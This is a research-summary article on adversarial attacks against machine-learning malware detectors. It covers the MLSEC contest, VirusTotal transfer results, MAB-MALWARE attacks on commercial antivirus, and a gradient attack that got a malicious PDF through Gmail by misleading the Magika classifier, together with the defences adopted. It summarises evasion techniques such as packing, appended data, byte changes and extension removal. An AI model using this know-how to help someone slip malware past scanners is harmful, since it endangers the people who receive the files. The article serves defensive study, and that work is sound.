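| Altered by the winning team | 62% |
| Original with sections of meaningless data added | 65% |
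| Original packaged with ordinary archiving software | 53% |

The winning team's altered files had evaded all three contest models every time, but on VirusTotal the alterations lowered the detection rate by only 17 percentage points. If 70 engines scanned each file, about 55 would detect the average original and about 43 the altered version. Some engines missed an original file but flagged the altered version.

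This comparison favours the commercial engines in one respect. The winning team could test its files on the contest models and revise them until they worked, but it did not target any antivirus product. The 17 points therefore measure how well an attack on the three contest models carried over to other detectors. An attacker who concentrated on one product might do much better.

The drop is also weak evidence about machine learning in particular. Adding meaningless data lowered detection by 14 points, nearly as much as the winning method, and ordinary packaging lowered it by 26. Many engines also use signatures, and changing a file can break a signature without evading any model. Ten files are too few to distinguish detection rates of 62% and 65%, but the results provide no evidence that the winning method worked better on products than tricks that need no knowledge of machine learning.

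Ceschin and colleagues scanned all fifty of their altered files and also found lower detection. They published the verdicts of five products whose makers say they use machine learning (CrowdStrike, Cylance, Cynet, Elastic and Palo Alto) on two samples, the one whose detection fell least after alteration and the one whose detection fell most. All five products flagged both originals. Three missed the altered version of the first sample, and four missed the altered version of the second. The alterations may therefore have affected these five products more than they affected the average engine, although two samples are too few to establish that.

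The names that the engines gave the altered files suggest how some engines still detected them. Twenty of the fifty files were given the name of a single malware family that criminals often distribute inside another program, so the engines had probably recognised the outer program and not the malware inside it. Ceschin and colleagues point out that their outer programs closely resembled one another, so a defender who caught one could search for similar files. A criminal who sent such files to thousands of people would run that risk with every copy, whereas a contestant needed each file to work only once.

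VirusTotal has long objected to people using its results to compare products. In a post first written in 2007, VirusTotal (2012) explained that its engines were command-line versions, which might lack the behavioural analysis and firewalls of the desktop products. Some engines were also designed for company gateways, where false alarms are less visible, so vendors can flag files more aggressively. VirusTotal's current documentation adds that antivirus companies often adjust their engines for the service, for example with stronger heuristics (general rules for spotting suspicious files) or signatures still being tested.

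These differences bias the results in both directions. An engine without behavioural analysis may miss malware that the full product would stop, while one with stronger heuristics may catch malware that the product would miss. The 62% is therefore a poor estimate of customers' protection. The fall from 79% to 62% is more informative because the same service scanned both versions, but it mostly reflects static detection.

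Results also depend on when a test is run. VirusTotal forwards missed malware to antivirus companies, so an engine that misses a file one week may detect it the next. Song and colleagues did not upload their altered files to VirusTotal because many companies retrain their models on submissions, and the files might have corrupted the training data.

### Attacks on installed antivirus products

Song and colleagues instead installed three leading antivirus products, which they did not name, on virtual machines. For comparison, they also attacked MalConv and EMBER, two of the models from the 2019 contest. Their program, MAB-MALWARE, received only each detector's verdict, as the contestants did in 2020. It tried different alterations, learned which ones tended to work, and, once a file evaded detection, removed every change that was not necessary for the evasion.

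The program evaded MalConv with 97.7% of the samples that the model had originally detected, and EMBER with 74.4%. It evaded the static detectors in the commercial products with between 32% and 48%. The comparison is approximate because the product tests used 1,000 samples and the model tests used 5,000, but the gap is large. Using EMBER's evasion rate as an estimate for these products would have overstated the true rate by at least half.

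Evasive files also transferred poorly from the contest models to the products. More than 80% of the files that fooled one machine-learning model fooled the other, but fewer than 7% transferred between those models and the commercial products. Differences in the files can explain why the contest entries still produced a 17-point drop on VirusTotal. Song and colleagues had reduced each file to the few changes needed to fool its own target, while the contest winners had hidden the entire malicious program, which removes evidence that almost any static detector might use.

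The products had weaknesses that the contest models lacked. Changing a single byte got 33 samples past one product, 32 past another and 3 past the third, presumably because the products had recognised those samples by an exact fingerprint. Such tiny changes did not fool EMBER or MalConv. A low evasion rate on the contest models would therefore not have guaranteed a low rate on these products.

### What happens when the malware runs

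Static detection is only one chance to stop malware, and MLSEC's rules suggest that detection at a later stage might have worked. An altered file had to leave the same traces in the sandbox as the original, so a product that recognised the original by those traces should in principle recognise the altered file too. The contest could not test this because of its five-second limit. Quiring and colleagues recommended adding dynamic analysis to PEberus.

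The argument has limits because the sandbox compared only certain traces, and a product may rely on others that the alteration does change. A product that watches behaviour also has to let the program start, and may recognise it as malicious only after it has done some damage.

In a small test of their own, Song and colleagues altered 30 samples of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, and then ran samples that had evaded static detection. Two of the three products tested blocked them. The third let all 30 run, and the ransomware encrypted the files and displayed its demands. But this product detected every sample when it had an internet connection, because it relied heavily on checks by the vendor's servers.

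Evading the static detector led to infection on one of three products, and only when that product was offline. Song and colleagues called the test preliminary, and they do not report whether the offline product would have stopped the unaltered ransomware once it was running. If it would not, its behavioural detector was weak, and the alterations mattered only because they defeated the static check.

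In its *VB100 FAQs*, Virus Bulletin describes a certification test of static detection, which shows files to antivirus products without running them. It considers this the most important layer of protection, since most users face common threats and nearly all products detect those statically. But it accepts that a product with an 87.34% static detection rate may protect customers as well as one with 99.5%, because later layers can catch malware as it unpacks itself. MLSEC's contestants altered common malware to make it unfamiliar, which leaves the later layers to catch it.

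Static checks matter even more where a system must judge a file before anyone opens it, which is how Song and colleagues justify research on static evasion. An email service, for example, must decide whether to deliver attachments across billions of messages.

### The Gmail study

The most detailed published attack on such a system is by Google and Google DeepMind researchers, in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025). They studied how Gmail scans attachments. Gmail works in stages because running the most advanced scanner on every file would be too slow and expensive. It first looks for known signatures, then identifies the file type and sends the file to a scanner for that type, such as PDF. One of the tools that identify file types is Magika, a neural network that reads 1,536 bytes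 from the beginning, middle and end of a file.

Magika identifies a file's type but does not decide whether the file is malicious. If it mistakes a PDF for something else, the PDF may go to a scanner that is bad at finding malicious PDFs. An attacker can then fool Magika and avoid the hard task of fooling the right scanner.

Google had published Magika, and Gmail was using the same parameters as the public version, so attackers could study the exact model on their own computers, as MLSEC's contestants did in 2019. Nasr and colleagues used the model's gradients, which measure how a small change in each byte would affect its output. They adapted other researchers' method for attacking language models, and restricted it to bytes that could change without breaking the file.

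| Target | Files tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Magika alone, files allowed to break | 1,130 files of 113 types | 5 changed bytes misled it in 90% of cases |
| Magika alone, files still valid | Seven common formats | 13 changed bytes misled it in 90% of cases |
| Gmail's whole pipeline | One malicious PDF | Gmail delivered it |

The 90% figure is Magika's failure rate, not Gmail's. The two are easy to confuse because the study's abstract gives the figure in the same sentence as the claim that the attack let the researchers send malware through Gmail. They tested the whole pipeline with a single PDF, chosen because popular antivirus scanners did not detect it, so the signature stage would not stop it. They also had to mislead other tools that identify file types and remove the file's extension, because Gmail appeared to send files with a PDF extension straight to the PDF scanner regardless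 of Magika's output.

The missing extension could also have hindered a real attack, because the recipient's computer might fail to open the file, though it opened correctly on one version of Linux. The test shows that a mistake by one component could let a malicious file through, but one file isn't enough to estimate how often this would happen.

Nasr and colleagues then tested defences. Retraining Magika and keeping the new version private cut the success rate of a 10-byte attack from 90% to 35%, but an attacker could regain much of that success by training several substitute models and finding changes that fooled all of them. Training Magika on altered files helped against small changes, but its accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97% when it was trained to resist 10-byte changes, and to below 90% when it was trained to resist 15-byte changes. On a service of Gmail's size, even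 a two-point loss would affect a very large number of files.

The defence they chose scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. It uses one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally applies many rounds. One round leaves enough of the original pattern for the model to learn from, but makes it hard for an outsider to predict how a changed byte will affect the result. When the researchers attacked the defended model using 512 substitute models trained with other keys, changing 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. The scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file, and Google added the defence to Gmail.

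The improvement is substantial, but the number of changed bytes is an imperfect measure of an attacker's effort. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker could change more bytes. The defence also depends on secrecy. Someone who obtained the model and its key, or could send it a very large number of test files, might still get past it.

### Two readings of the 2020 contest

Participants in MLSEC drew different lessons from it. Ceschin and colleagues concluded that attacks were "more practical in real life models than previously thought", and cited their VirusTotal results as evidence of the attacks' effect on products. They thought machine-learning detectors would have to become much more robust to be useful in practice. But Quiring and colleagues concluded that existing methods "can be hardened against attacks" if defenders analyse their weak points carefully.

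Both teams were describing PEberus. It let through all fifty of the winning team's files, which is enough to support the first conclusion. The second conclusion is based on the other attackers' results. One contestant who added digital signatures to the malware got only 18% of the files past PEberus. Another used an automated search to add content from harmless programs and had no success against it.

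Which lesson matters more depends on the attacker. A company that expects to be attacked by a skilled team should worry about the one method that worked every time. An antivirus vendor faces a huge number of attackers of varying ability, so a defence that stops most of them is useful even if the best get through. Quiring and colleagues' claim is narrower than it may sound, since they admit that static analysis could not cope with hidden malware. The VirusTotal results support Ceschin and colleagues' claim only for the static parts of products.

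### Counting queries and counting days

MLSEC broke ties by query count, which researchers also often use to measure an attacker's effort. This measure can be misleading, as the organisers' records of the four perfect scores in the 42-day phishing track of 2021 show.

| Place | Queries | Day of last submission |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | 41 |
| 3rd | 608 | 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | 42 or earlier |

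The third-placed contestant worked alone and had finished by day 12. The two winners, from Kaspersky, made their first submission on day 31 and their last on the final day. They knew from the public scoreboard how few queries they needed to win, and used considerable expertise to edit the pages by hand. The fourth team appears to have automated its attack, which used about 31 times as many queries as the winners' but may have taken much less human work.

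The dates don't show how many hours anyone spent, and the winners had a reason to wait, but they do show that the attack with the fewest queries was not the quickest. Which is better for a criminal depends on the target. Thousands of queries might be practical against a detector that runs on the criminal's own computer, but could expose the attack on a service that monitors its users. A low query count in MLSEC is therefore evidence that an attack could go unnoticed, but it doesn't show that the attack was easy.

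### Whether companies need robust models

Even an effective attack may not justify an expensive defence. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should not build robust models, which an attacker can't easily manipulate. Such models cost more to train and usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, and their benefit depends on how many inputs are attacks.

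They set this out in a simple calculation. Let *A* be the accuracy of a standard model, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost by making the model robust. Suppose that every attack fools the standard model, that the robust model does no worse on attacks than on other inputs, and that all errors cost the same. Leaving aside the cost of training, the robust model is worthwhile only if

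*z* < *A* × *p*.

If the standard model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the accuracy loss *z* must be below 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model has to be more than 94.05% accurate. Even that loss could be serious for a malware detector, because if it consisted entirely of false alarms, it would add 950 of them per 100,000 files. But a successful attack may do far more harm than a false alarm, and Raff and colleagues accept that this can reverse the answer.

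They recommend looking for protection outside the model first. A company can restrict who may send queries, check a random selection of the model's decisions, or retrain it regularly so that old attacks stop working. They also note that malware writers can already evade antivirus software with widely available packing tools, which hide a program's contents, so they have little need to attack the model mathematically. Balazs's scans fit this view, since ordinary packaging reduced detection more than the winning contest entry did.

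But antivirus software is one of the exceptions Raff and colleagues make to their general argument against robust models. Anyone can obtain a home antivirus product and study it, which allowed researchers to exploit Cylance's exemptions for harmless programs. Raff and colleagues consider robust machine learning one of the few workable remedies. Their argument therefore does not make MLSEC's results irrelevant. The 2019 contest, with its open models, resembled the situation in which they think robustness is most useful.

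Nasr and colleagues challenge the related belief that gradient attacks are seldom the easiest option for a criminal. They argue that in Gmail, fooling Magika with a standard gradient attack was easier than disguising malware well enough to fool the specialised scanner. Their experiment makes this plausible, but they did not measure how much effort either approach took. They also began with a PDF that popular scanners already missed, so the gradient attack was only part of the evasion.

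Their defence, however, is close to what Raff and colleagues recommend. Training Magika to resist altered files made it noticeably less accurate, and the researchers abandoned that approach. The secret key gave better protection against attackers who had studied the public model, with a much smaller loss of accuracy. MLSEC's defenders had some of the same protection from 2020, when the organisers stopped giving attackers access to most of the models.
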